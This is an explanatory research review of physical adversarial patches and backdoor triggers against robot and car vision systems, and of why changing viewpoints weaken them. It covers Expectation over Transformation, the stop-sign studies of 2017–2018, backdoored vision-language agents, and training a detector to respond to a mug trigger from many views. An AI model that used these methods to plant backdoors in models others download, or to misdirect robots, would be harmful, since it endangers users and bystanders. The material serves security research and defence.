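# Why object-trigger attacks on robot vision lose effect when the viewpoint changes

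## Triggers, moving cameras and the need for a constant appearance

Many robots now use machine-learning models to choose their movements from camera images. An attacker who cannot reach the robot's software may still be able to place an object in its surroundings, such as a printed sheet on a wall, a mug on a table or a patterned bottle on a shelf. If the model misreads that object, or if the object triggers behaviour that somebody hid in the model during training, the robot does the wrong thing, such as driving past a stop sign, picking up the wrong item or walking to the wrong place. Much of the early research on such attacks used single images. A moving robot's camera records the same object at different sizes and angles, and sometimes the object is partly hidden or out of view, so an attack that works on one image can fail on the next.

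### Seeing and acting in a loop

A robot with a camera works in a cycle. The camera takes an image, a model picks an action, the motors carry it out, and the camera takes the next image from wherever the robot has ended up. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle for a household agent built on a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. At each step, the agent's action depends on the user's instruction, a record of earlier actions and their results, and the current camera image. The environment then returns a new image, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or a stop condition ends it. Vision in which the system's own movement changes what its camera sees next is called embodied perception.

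In pure navigation, the robot's actions change its viewpoint but not the room. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly-supervised VLM-guided Partial Contrastive Learning for Visual Language Navigation*, describe an agent that steps forward and loses sight of a lamp, then turns left, which brings an armchair into view and takes some books out of view. Their causal diagram has a fixed layer of objects, a viewpoint that changes with each action, and an observation that depends on both. An attacker who places an object in the room controls one element of the fixed layer, but the model receives only the observation, which also depends on how the robot moves.

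The loop can help or hinder an attacker. In their survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), Ma, Guo and colleagues argue that small perception errors grow as they pass through perception, decision and action, partly because these systems seldom pass uncertainty from one stage to the next and so continue when they should slow down or look again. By this account, one bad frame can do a lot of damage. But each action also produces a new image, which gives the model another chance to identify the object correctly. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the attack keeps working as the view changes.

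### What the attacker controls

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Strictly, "trigger" refers only to backdoors, though people sometimes use it for any object that causes an error. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017. Its designers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images, so the classifier learned to link the patch to the new label. Physical objects can also be triggers. The NIST report cites a study that poisoned face recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings.

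A backdoor attacker therefore needs some control over training, through either the data or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In the scenario of Zhan and colleagues, the attacker fine-tunes a model, publishes it as an improved version and waits for people to download it. The trigger can then be an everyday object in the scene, such as the knife in their example.

An adversarial patch is a flat printed pattern optimised to mislead a model that the attacker has not changed. The attacker controls only the scene where the patch hangs, but needs the target model or a similar one to optimise the pattern against. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes stickers and whole-sign posters as the most widely used means of attacking traffic-sign recognition, since they are cheap and easy to put up.

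An adversarial texture is also an optimised pattern, and the attacker again controls only the scene, but the pattern wraps around a three-dimensional object. Some part of the pattern on a wrapped bottle therefore always faces the camera, while a flat patch disappears when the camera looks along its surface.

In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between adversarial attacks on the input and backdoors inside the model. They also separate physical attacks from digital ones, which change pixel values directly. Of the 29 adversarial attacks on visual perception in their table, 15 are digital. An attacker who edits the image after the camera has taken it can paste a pattern at the same size and place in every frame, so the robot's movement does not weaken the attack. Success rates from digital tests are therefore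 a poor guide to how well an attack will work with a printed object on a table.

### The consistency requirement

The difficulty for physical attacks has a compact statement. Write *v* for a view, meaning the camera's position and direction together with conditions such as the light. Write *x*(*v*) for the image that the camera records from that view, *f* for the model, and *y*\* for the output that the attacker wants. Let *V* be the set of views on which the attack depends. The consistency requirement is then

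*f*(*x*(*v*)) = *y*\* for every *v* in *V*.

The object enters this condition only through *x*(*v*), which changes with the view even though the object stays the same. The model has no other information about the object. For a classifier, *y*\* may be a single label. The condition is harder to meet for a model that outputs movements, because moving a robot arm to a particular spot takes different commands from different starting positions, so the wanted output also changes with the view.

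The attacker has little control over *V*, because it is determined by the robot's path, which the attack itself changes. If a patch makes a robot turn left, for example, the patch moves towards the right edge of the image or out of it, and the attack must then work from the new view. A backdoored model must also behave normally from every view in which the trigger is absent, or users will notice that something is wrong with it.

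### Why the image changes

Distance and tilt do the most predictable damage. In a simple camera model, a patch of width *w* at distance *d* covers *f*·*w*/*d* pixels across, where *f* now stands for the camera's focal length in pixels. Tilting the patch shrinks one of its two sides by the cosine of the viewing angle φ, which is the angle between the camera's line of sight and the perpendicular to the surface, with 0° for a head-on view. Multiplying the sides gives

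area ≈ (*f*·*w*/*d*)² · cos φ.

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 200 pixels views a patch 10 cm square and produces an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for vision models. Many current models cut the image into square tiles, often 14 pixels on a side, and turn each tile into one unit of input. At that size, each tile covers 196 pixels and the image holds 256 tiles.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Size in the image | Area in pixels | Area in 14-pixel tiles |
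|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0° | 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 m | 60° | 40 × 20 | 800 | 4.1 |
| 1.5 m | 0° | 13 × 13 | 178 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 m | 60° | 13 × 7 | 89 | 0.45 |

Moving the camera one step back and round to the side shrinks the patch in the image from eight tiles to less than half of one. The image also loses detail with distance, because each pixel covers 2.5 mm of the print at half a metre and 7.5 mm at a metre and a half, and anything finer blurs into an average. An optimised pattern whose effect depends on fine detail is therefore lost well before the patch itself disappears from the image.

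Wrapping the pattern around a bottle solves part of this problem. A camera on any side records nearly half of the bottle's surface, and the strip within 60° of directly facing the camera fills about 87% of the bottle's width in the image. But a camera that moves to the opposite side records only the other half of the pattern, so each half must be able to trigger the attack on its own. The bottle also shrinks in the image with distance, as much as a flat sheet of paper does.

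Occlusion and the edge of the frame remove the object from view altogether. The camera in the example has a field of view of about 58°. Agents in simulated navigation tests commonly turn in steps of 15°, so two turns move the centre of a patch from the middle of the image to just beyond its edge. *PInVerify* (Jiang, 2026), a benchmark in which an agent has to check whether it has found the right object, divides the surroundings of each object into six sectors. A sector is a "trap view" if the robot can reach it but too little of the object shows from there, because the object hides its own far side, furniture stands in the way or the angle is extreme. Sectors blocked by a wall or a cupboard are unreachable. An unreachable sector can help an attacker by taking views out of *V*, but a trap view on the robot's route breaks any attack that needs the object to stay in sight.

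Changes in lighting alter pixel values even when the camera is still, and a glossy print can reflect a lamp's glare at one angle but show its pattern clearly at another. Camera movement also adds blur. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how such disturbances affect ordinary navigation, with no attacker present. Changes in lighting or camera height typically lowered the agents' scores by around 10%. Motion blur cut one agent's success rate from 57.0% to 35.3%, and an oscillating viewpoint cut it to 20.1%. These rates are for completing whole routes, so they do not isolate recognition of any one object, but they suggest that lighting changes are a smaller problem than an unsteady camera.

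### Models that lose the object

Even a large, well-lit and unobstructed object can give a model trouble, because the model may represent it differently from different angles. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and later stages work from those. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, measured how much the features of nine widely used models shift when the camera moves a little. For each view *v* they took the set *N*(*v*) of neighbouring views and averaged the distance between the features:

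instability(*v*) = (1/|*N*(*v*)|) · Σ distance(features at *v*, features at *u*), summed over *u* in *N*(*v*).

One of their two collections has 8,200 household objects from a shop catalogue, each rendered from 72 angles 5° apart. The unstable views were either accidental or unusual. In an accidental view, the camera lines up with the object in a way that hides its shape, as when a painting is seen edge-on. In an unusual view, the object is clearly visible, but the training data contained few pictures from that side. For example, a mattress seen from the front can look like a closed laptop. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had the right category among its top five guesses for 69% of stable views, 43% of unusual views and 3% of accidental ones.

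The nine models agreed moderately on which views were accidental, with an average overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overlap on unusual views was 0.12. Because of that low overlap, an attacker who designs a pattern on one model for use against another can learn little about the second model's bad angles from those of the first. The study's threshold limits what one can conclude. Michalkiewicz and colleagues set the cut-off at the 97th percentile of their score, so only about 3% of views count as unstable, and a robot's route past an object might include few of them.

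More recent work finds losses less confined to unusual angles. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well models pick out the same objects as the viewpoint moves away from the reference images. Every model got worse with each increase in angle, and the biggest drops came between 15° and 30°. Yet a patch viewed at 30° appears only 13% smaller in area than it does head-on. If the matching results carry over to attack objects, a model's response may start to change while the object still looks much the same to a person.

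Vision-language models also have trouble when the viewpoint changes. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) found that both open and proprietary models struggle to match objects between views. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models recognise the layout of a scene from a new direction. Their pooled accuracy fell from 61% with no change of viewpoint to 32% at 45° and 15% at 135°, while human accuracy never fell below 75%. This second result is only loosely relevant to attacks, because recognising a layout differs from identifying a single object and the models were already weak before the camera moved.

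The same weakness is more severe in robot control. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which camera changes cut the success rate of such models from over 90% to below 30%. *ProGAL-VLA* (2026) reports that the open model OpenVLA succeeded in 1.2% of trials after a moderate shift of viewpoint, compared with 85.1% for the paper's own model, which reasons about objects in three dimensions. Training can also help. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested real robots with camera positions not used in training. Training a model to act consistently across cameras raised its successes on a task with a headphone stand from 5 to 14 out of 30. The same method succeeded in all 30 trials of a task with a laptop lid, which is larger and easier to see.

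These studies measured ordinary tasks without an attacker, so it is an inference, though a short one, that unstable recognition makes attacks fail. A model that cannot recognise the same mug from two sides is unlikely to do so when the mug serves as a trigger. By the same reasoning, a model that recognises objects reliably from every angle is better for controlling a robot, but it may also make a backdoor's trigger more reliable.

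### Once or always

The requirement is harder to meet when *V* contains more views. Some attacks have to work in only one frame, while others must work in every frame. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of succeeding in any given frame, and the robot takes ten independent frames. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, but the chance of success in all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%. Even an attack with a 90% chance per frame would succeed in all ten only about 35% of the time.

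Wang, Xie and colleagues ran into this difference in commercial cars. They tested traffic-sign recognition in four vehicle models and found that three of them remember a sign. After an exposure of one to three seconds, these cars retained the detection for the full 60 seconds of the longest test, and dropped it only when they had driven past the sign's position. Hiding a real sign from such a car means succeeding at every moment at which the car could detect it. Making a false sign appear takes one success. If *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the chances of success at *m* such moments, then

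hiding succeeds with probability *p*₁·*p*₂·…·*p*ₘ,

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₘ).

With five moments at 50% each, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and appearing about 97%. Averaging over frames, the usual practice, gives 50% for both. An attack that always fails in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half also averages 50%, but it never hides a sign from a car with memory and always plants a false one. When Wang and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks to account for this memory, some that had scored roughly 50% to 90% under the old measures scored 6.6% or less.

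Their road tests of hiding attacks also support this. The attacks failed completely in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred attacks between research models. Memory explains only part of the road results, because the one vehicle without it also resisted every attack, and both successes came on a vehicle that has it. The attackers had to design their patterns on other models, and poor transfer to the cars' own software probably explains much of the failure. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) had already examined whether fooling a detector leads to a violation once tracking, planning and control are involved. Its redesigned attack, which takes those parts into account, raised the rate of violations by around 70%.

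Some attacks on robots need to succeed in only one frame, while others need to succeed repeatedly. In Zhan and colleagues' formal description of their backdoor, the agent switches to the attacker's policy at the first frame in which the trigger is visible, and stays there. An adversarial patch meant to drag a robot arm off course throughout a task has to keep working, or the arm recovers. However, a backdoor that needs only one frame can also be set off by a single error. If a model activates by mistake in 1% of trigger-free frames, it would do so at least once in 63% of runs of 100 independent frames. A study of backdoors therefore needs to report the false triggering rate, the share of trigger-free trials in which the backdoor activates anyway, alongside its attack success rate.

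All of these figures assume independent frames, but consecutive images show the same object under the same lamp from almost the same angle. According to *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014), a detector's images are correlated through their shared surroundings, so its responses are correlated too. Whether errors repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, treats position errors caused by rain or snow as independent from one frame to the next, but not errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car, which is still there in the following frame. A printed patch also stays in place between frames, so the errors it causes are much more like those from the car's surface than those from the weather.

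*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) handles this with a hidden state, detectable or not, that carries over from step to step with some probability of changing. A chain of the same kind can be applied to the example. If the overall success rate stays at 30%, but a success follows a success 86% of the time and a failure follows a failure 94% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten frames drops from 97% to about 60%. The chance of ten in a row rises from 0.0006% to nearly 8%. If the frames were perfectly correlated, both would be 30%. Correlation thus narrows the gap between the two kinds of attack, and multiplying per-frame rates exaggerates it. Repeated runs of the same approach aren't independent either. If a patch fails at a certain bend because of the angle, it will most likely fail there on every run.

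### Ways to keep the response constant

An attacker can keep a trigger's appearance consistent by choosing an object such as a plain red balloon, which looks like nearly the same disc from every side. Zhan and colleagues mention an earlier attack on driving models that used red balloons, and note that household objects vary far more in appearance in front of a moving agent. Limiting the angles from which the camera can see the object has a similar effect, for instance by placing it in a corridor that robots enter from only one end. Distance, light and occlusion still vary in both cases.

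An attacker who cannot find such an object can use Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which optimises a pattern for its average effect over many sampled views and conditions instead of for one image. A strong average effect is a weaker requirement than the condition above, which covers every view in *V*, so a pattern can do very well on average and still fail from the angle at which the robot decides what to do.

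The attacker can also leave the object alone and train the model to recognise the trigger from any side. Only a backdoor attack can do this, because it requires access to training. Zhan and colleagues place their trigger objects in many scenes and positions and train the model on the resulting views, together with pairs of images that differ only in whether the trigger is present. The model has to respond to a knife in the sink or on the sofa and ignore a spoon in either place. *StepTrigger* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) avoids the camera entirely by using a trigger that a four-legged robot senses through its feet.

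## Printed stop signs and the first dispute over viewpoint, 2017–2018

In 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio altered pictures so that an image classifier mislabelled them, then printed the pictures and photographed the prints. The classifier still mislabelled many of the photographs. But the prints had been photographed almost straight on, and software had warped and cropped each photo back into a square before classification. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these conditions don't hold for a car. As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows and tilts in the image, so a pattern that works only within a small range of distances will cause errors in only a few frames. A simple majority vote over the frames would then give the right answer.

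### Two distances and a drive

Lu and colleagues photographed real stop signs from a car, then used three standard methods to alter 100 of the pictures so that YOLO, a widely used object detector, would miss the sign. Each method altered one image at a time without accounting for other views. The team printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because the prints were small, these distances correspond to viewing a real sign from a few metres away. Of the altered images that had fooled YOLO on screen, the team measured the share it recognised correctly after printing and photographing, which they called the destruction rate.

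The destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m for one method, from 51% to 93% for another, and from 78% to 82% for the third, which was weak at both distances. The detector found 65% of the unaltered prints at 0.5 m but only 28% at 1.5 m, so at the longer distance it missed most signs, altered or not.

Moving the camera back did not always weaken the attack. The team made a second set of patterns against a traffic-sign classifier, and these came out coarser. For one method, the destruction rate of these patterns fell from 70% to 22% as the camera moved back. A pattern made for one image seems to work best at one distance and to weaken closer or farther away.

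For the road test, the team fixed larger posters to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign a sports ball for two frames, which the team attributed to ordinary detector error. They tested angle only briefly. At about 20 cm, the detector labelled an altered sign a toilet from one camera position, but it recognised the clean sign from every position.

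The title claimed more than these tests could support, since nobody had yet tried to make a pattern for a moving camera. Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could make one that worked from most views.

### Optimising over many views

Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website dated 17 July, and agreed that ordinary attacks are fragile. A picture of a cat, altered so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, was labelled a cat again after being enlarged by 0.2%. The post then presented images that still fooled the classifier as their size, rotation and position changed.

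Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named the method Expectation over Transformation. Let *x* be the original image and *x*′ the altered one. Let *t* be a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size, drawn at random from a chosen distribution *T*. With *y*\* again standing for the output that the attacker wants, the method looks for the *x*′ that achieves

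maximum of 𝔼[log *P*(*y*\* | *t*(*x*′))], with *t* drawn from *T*, subject to |*x*′ − *x*| ≤ ε at every pixel.

The symbol 𝔼 means the average over *T*, *P* is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's label, and ε limits how far any pixel may change. The optimisation repeats a short cycle. It samples a transformation and renders the image that a camera would record under it. It measures the loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's label a high probability. After doing this for several samples, it averages the results and changes the pattern slightly in the direction that improves the average. Then it draws new samples. Nobody can compute an average over every possible view, but a sample will do, because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

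∇𝔼[log *P*(*y*\* | *t*(*x*′))] ≈ (1/*n*) · Σ ∇log *P*(*y*\* | *tᵢ*(*x*′)), summed over *n* sampled transformations *tᵢ*.

Averaging the logarithm of the probability, rather than the probability itself, favours patterns that work consistently across views. Suppose one pattern gives the attacker's label a probability of 90% in nine views out of ten and 1% in the tenth, while another gives 60% in all ten. The first has the higher average probability, 81% against 60%, but the lower average logarithm, −0.56 against −0.51, so the optimisation selects the second. If the bad view is only one in twenty, the first pattern's average logarithm rises to −0.33 and the optimisation selects it, even though it fails completely from one direction.

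Athalye and Sutskever compared three ways to make the cat image fool a classifier at every magnification from 1× to 5×. An attack on the single image worked only at 1×. An attack on five fixed sizes worked at those sizes but failed between them. EOT, which drew sizes from the whole range, worked throughout the range.

In October 2017 an expanded version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* extended the method to solid objects. Each transformation now included a full three-dimensional rendering, and the distribution of transformations also covered lighting, camera noise and errors in printed colour. The team 3D-printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82% of its photographs and a baseball "espresso" in 59%. Most of the remaining photographs were also misclassified. The turtle's second most common label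 was "revolver". labsix's announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), said the turtle was classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint", a stronger claim than the 82% result supports.

The turtle was good evidence against the claim that a change of angle protects a classifier, but weaker evidence about changes in distance. The optimisation allowed any rotation but varied the camera's distance by only a fifth, whereas a sign becomes eight times as wide in a car's camera image as the car drives from 12 m to 1.5 m away.

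### Real signs and cropped pictures

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested full-size road signs over a similar range. Their method also averages over views, but it takes some of them from photographs of a real sign, because synthetic changes can miss physical effects. They made one pattern as a poster covering the whole stop sign and others as black and white stickers that resemble graffiti or abstract art.

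In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away. The viewing angle reached 60°, but only at the closest distance. An attack counted as a success if the classifier labelled the altered stop sign "Speed Limit 45" and had labelled a clean sign correctly from the same position. The poster and the abstract stickers succeeded from all 15 positions. The graffiti stickers succeeded from 10, and four of their five failures came at 5 feet. In the drive-by tests, a car approached on a straight road from about 250 feet (76 m) at up to 20 mph, and the researchers scored every tenth frame. The poster succeeded in 100% of these frames and the abstract stickers in 84.8%. A version of the stickers made for a second classifier succeeded from 80% of positions in the stationary tests and in 87.5% of frames in the drive-by tests.

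The team also put a sticker on a coffee mug to make a general-purpose classifier label it a cash machine. This worked in 10 of 14 photographs, and all four failures were in photographs taken from two feet or more away.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied in October 2017 with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates, saying the effect was too obvious to need statistics.

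Their explanation was based on the difference between a classifier, which labels an already framed picture, and a detector, which searches a whole scene, draws boxes around objects and labels the boxes. Eykholt's team had cropped every sign by hand and resized the crop before classifying it. Once resized, a tight crop from 40 feet looks much like a less detailed crop from 5 feet, and the resizing also removes much of the slant. This preparation had therefore removed much of the variation the test was meant to include. A detector's boxes also sit slightly off the object, which shifts the pattern inside the box, and the detector can use the surroundings as evidence.

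Eykholt and colleagues later tested the effect of cropping with random crops that still contained most of the sign. The abstract stickers produced the attacker's label in 70% of cases on one classifier and 60% on the other, and a wrong label of any kind in 90% and 100%, respectively. Careful cropping thus explains part of the original success, but far from all of it.

The test by Lu and colleagues could not show how much of the signs' failure against YOLO came from changing views and how much from changing models. Eykholt's team had designed the signs against two small classifiers, and a pattern designed on one model often fails on another even when the camera stays still. Lu and colleagues concluded only that no evidence yet existed of a physical object that could fool a detector, and did not claim that one was impossible.

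### Signs designed against detectors

The first evidence came in December, when Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) reported in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* a video in which YOLO recognised a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake. In the same month, three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), fooled detectors themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, they needed only a tiny change to make Faster R-CNN miss a sign in one image, but a drastic change to make it miss the sign across a video.

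Their printed signs fooled the detector much less often than the digital versions. When they inserted any of three patterns into video by computer, the detector found the sign in at most 10 of 110 frames. When printed, two of the three patterns made little difference. With the third and most extreme pattern, the detector found the sign in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for an ordinary sign nearby. Even this pattern was unreliable at close range. With a dark print against the sky, the detector found the sign in 26 of 27 near frames.

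In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) applied EOT to Faster R-CNN and drove towards the printed signs across a car park, with a real stop sign beside each as a control. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It labelled one altered sign a person in 190 of 405 frames, found nothing there in 214 and recognised it as a stop sign in one. It never recognised either of the other two altered signs as a stop sign.

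In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues described their attack on YOLO more fully. Their first patterns had failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image, so they added random positions and rotations to the optimisation. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Study and sign | Model | What counts as success | Lab | Outdoors, moving camera |
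|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2017, poster | Sign classifier, hand-cropped images | Label "Speed Limit 45" | 100% | 100% |
| Same study, abstract stickers | Same | Same | 100% | 84.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, "person" sign | Faster R-CNN | Label "person" | 87% | 47% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018, poster | YOLO v2 | No stop sign found | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Same study, stickers | YOLO v2 | Same | 85.0% | 63.5% |
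| Same study, poster | Faster R-CNN, using the pattern made for YOLO | Same | 85.9% | 40.2% |

These results contradict the reassurance in the first paper's title. They also weaken the proposal for a majority vote, which helps only if the attack fails in most frames. In the outdoor poster test, YOLO missed the sign in 156 of 215 frames, so a majority vote over the whole approach would have missed it too. A rule that keeps a sign in memory after a brief detection would have caught it, because YOLO detected the sign in the other 59 frames. Most of the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested years later behave this way.

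The sceptics were right that a change of view defeats most attacks made for a single view, and that tests on cropped pictures overstate how well attacks work. But variation in the view does not by itself protect a system, because an attacker who can roughly predict the distances and angles can include them in the optimisation.

### What wider coverage costs

One pattern has to serve all the sampled views, which usually makes it more conspicuous. When Chen and colleagues printed fainter versions of their signs, the success rate of the "person" sign in the lab fell from 87% to 13%. A smaller drawback is the extra computation. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on traffic signs, notes that sampling more transformations makes a pattern more robust but requires proportionally more computation. The views can also conflict, because coarse shapes survive at a distance while fine detail works close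 up. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Patch* that optimising for many distances at once can weaken the attack overall. If the range is too wide, there may be no pattern that works across it.

EOT also guarantees nothing outside the range the attacker sampled. At 5 feet and a viewing angle of 60°, Faster R-CNN recognised all three of Chen and colleagues' strongest signs as stop signs. The team said this was because they had not simulated that distortion. Eykholt and colleagues likewise found that their patterns failed at sharp angles, long distances and in poor light, when the camera could record only the sign's shape, main colour and lettering.

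EOT remains a standard tool in 2026, including for patches aimed at robot arms, as in *TRAP* (2026) and *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026). In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured how much it helps by placing patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes and moving a virtual camera around them. EOT with realistic geometry widened the set of views from which a patch worked, but success often still collapsed outside a narrow range. They also found that researchers can badly overestimate an attack's success if they use the common shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into an image. In close views from a steep angle, this shortcut predicted high success where the printed patch almost never worked. Sampling more views during EOT cannot restore the pixels that a flat patch loses when the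 camera sees it from the side.

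## A mug as a trigger for an object detector

A solid object stays visible from every side, and a backdoor attacker can train the model on pictures taken all around it. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) did this with a mug and an object detector in *DETOUR*. They report that the mug sets off the backdoor almost anywhere in the image, and their evidence for this is good. They also conclude that it works from any angle, but they barely tested this.

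### A pattern tied to its place

Early backdoor attacks stamped one small pattern at the same spot in every poisoned image. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when the pattern appears elsewhere. They trained classifiers on images of 32 by 32 pixels, with a black and grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner. With the square in its usual place, the attack success rate was 100%: every triggered image from another class received the attacker's label. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the rate to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also weakened the attack, but brightening them did not.

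Such a backdoor is easy to defeat. When Li and colleagues mirrored each image before classification, which put the trigger in the wrong corner, the attack's success rate fell to about 1% and normal accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Shrinking the image slightly and padding it at random stopped the attack nearly as well, but reduced normal accuracy by roughly three to four points.

An attacker can get round both defences by applying the same random changes to the poisoned images during training. When Li and colleagues did so, the attack's success rate returned to 100%. They also photographed a few printed images from near and far. The retrained backdoor worked in every picture they showed and the original worked in none, but there were too few pictures to estimate a success rate.

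This work is six years old and used small classifiers. The detectors that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 have the same weakness.

### What a detector learns from one corner

Liu and colleagues attacked DETR, a detector built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Before turning to the mug, they used a random square pattern in the top left corner of images 640 pixels wide, and relabelled every object in those images as "person". Let *p* be the trigger's position, *s* its size and *v* the side from which it is seen. Alongside the usual loss on clean images, this training minimises

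𝔼[loss(*f*(*x* with the trigger at *p*₀, *s*₀, *v*₀), *y*\*)], averaged over images *x*.

Because *p*₀, *s*₀ and *v*₀ never change, the rule "this pattern, in this corner, at this size" fits the training data exactly as well as the rule "this pattern, anywhere". No poisoned example has the pattern in the middle of the image, so training doesn't push the model to respond to it there. The rest of the image looks ordinary and favours the normal answer.

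How far the response spreads beyond the corner depends on the network. Convolutional layers, which process the image first, respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. But DETR then adds position information to each part of the image because it has to output where objects are. Size also matters, because a pattern that fills one cell of the model's internal grid fills four at twice the width, and so produces different features.

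Liu and colleagues measured the spread by sliding the trigger across a grid of 144 positions, 50 pixels apart. The attack succeeded 3.6% to 4.4% of the time on average, and the trigger's size made little difference. A backdoor that worked perfectly at only one position would average 0.7%, so these results are equivalent to perfect success at five or six positions. Within a region of 80 by 80 pixels at the trained corner, average success was higher, rising from 12.8% for the smallest trigger to 51.3% for the largest.

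In another scan close to the corner, success stayed at about 83% whether the trigger moved in steps of two, three or four pixels. Liu and colleagues describe this as location-agnostic activation, but every position in the scan was near the one used in training. The result shows only that the trigger doesn't have to line up with the model's grid.

They then left the trigger in its corner and changed its size. For a model trained with a trigger 50 pixels wide, success peaked at that width, at 87% if the trigger replaced the pixels beneath it and 76% if its values were added to them. At 100 pixels, equivalent to halving the camera's distance, the rates fell to about 70% for replacement and 30% for addition. At 10 pixels, equivalent to five times the distance, they were below 10% and around 20%. A robot that backed away from such a trigger would escape most of its effect, even if the trigger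 stayed in the same corner of the image.

*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of trigger size alone, using an older attack that makes objects disappear. The attack succeeds when the detector fails to find a triggered object under its true class. With the trigger at its trained size, the attack succeeded on 62% of objects for Faster R-CNN. When the trigger was scaled to each object, success fell to 38%, and it fell by 19 and 23 percentage points on two other detectors. Training with triggers of random sizes removed the drop on all three. Size dependence therefore seems to come more from the training examples than from any fixed limit of the detectors.

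### Training on many views

The remedy is to vary during training whatever will vary when the attack is used. The attacker draws the position, size and side at random, and minimises

𝔼[loss(*f*(*x* with the trigger at *p*, *s*, *v*), *y*\*)], averaged over *x*, *p*, *s* and *v*.

This is the same kind of average as in EOT, but training changes the model and leaves the mug as it is. The mug can therefore look entirely ordinary, without the conspicuous patterns that wide coverage usually requires. Like Zhan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who trains the model and then publishes it.

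The researchers photographed a mug from different viewpoints and pasted these pictures, at different sizes and positions, into images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Their published algorithm uses one view of the mug in each pass through the training data, so the model learned from at most 20 views over 20 passes.

The table compares this attack with BadNets, the 2017 method of stamping a patch in a fixed place. Both triggers are 50 pixels wide. "Corner" is the success rate with the trigger at the top left, and "all positions" is the average over the whole grid.

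| Attacker's goal | Fixed patch, corner | Fixed patch, all positions | Mug, corner | Mug, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label objects "person" | 85.2% | 4.5% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Shift every label to another class | 84.8% | 7.3% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Invent objects of a chosen class | 100% | 27.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Invent objects of any class | 100% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| Hide one class of object | 99.6% | 9.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
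| Hide every object | 96.7% | 16.2% | 97.7% | 90.6% |

Averaged over the six goals, moving the trigger away from the corner cut the fixed patch's success rate from 94.4% to 20.5%, but the mug's only from 94.2% to 91.4%. With triggers 70 pixels wide, the patch averaged 19.4% over all positions and the mug 87.4%. Accuracy on clean images changed little for five of the goals, but for the sixth, making the detector report nonexistent objects of any class, it fell from 72.2 to 64.4 on the standard scale of 0 to 100.

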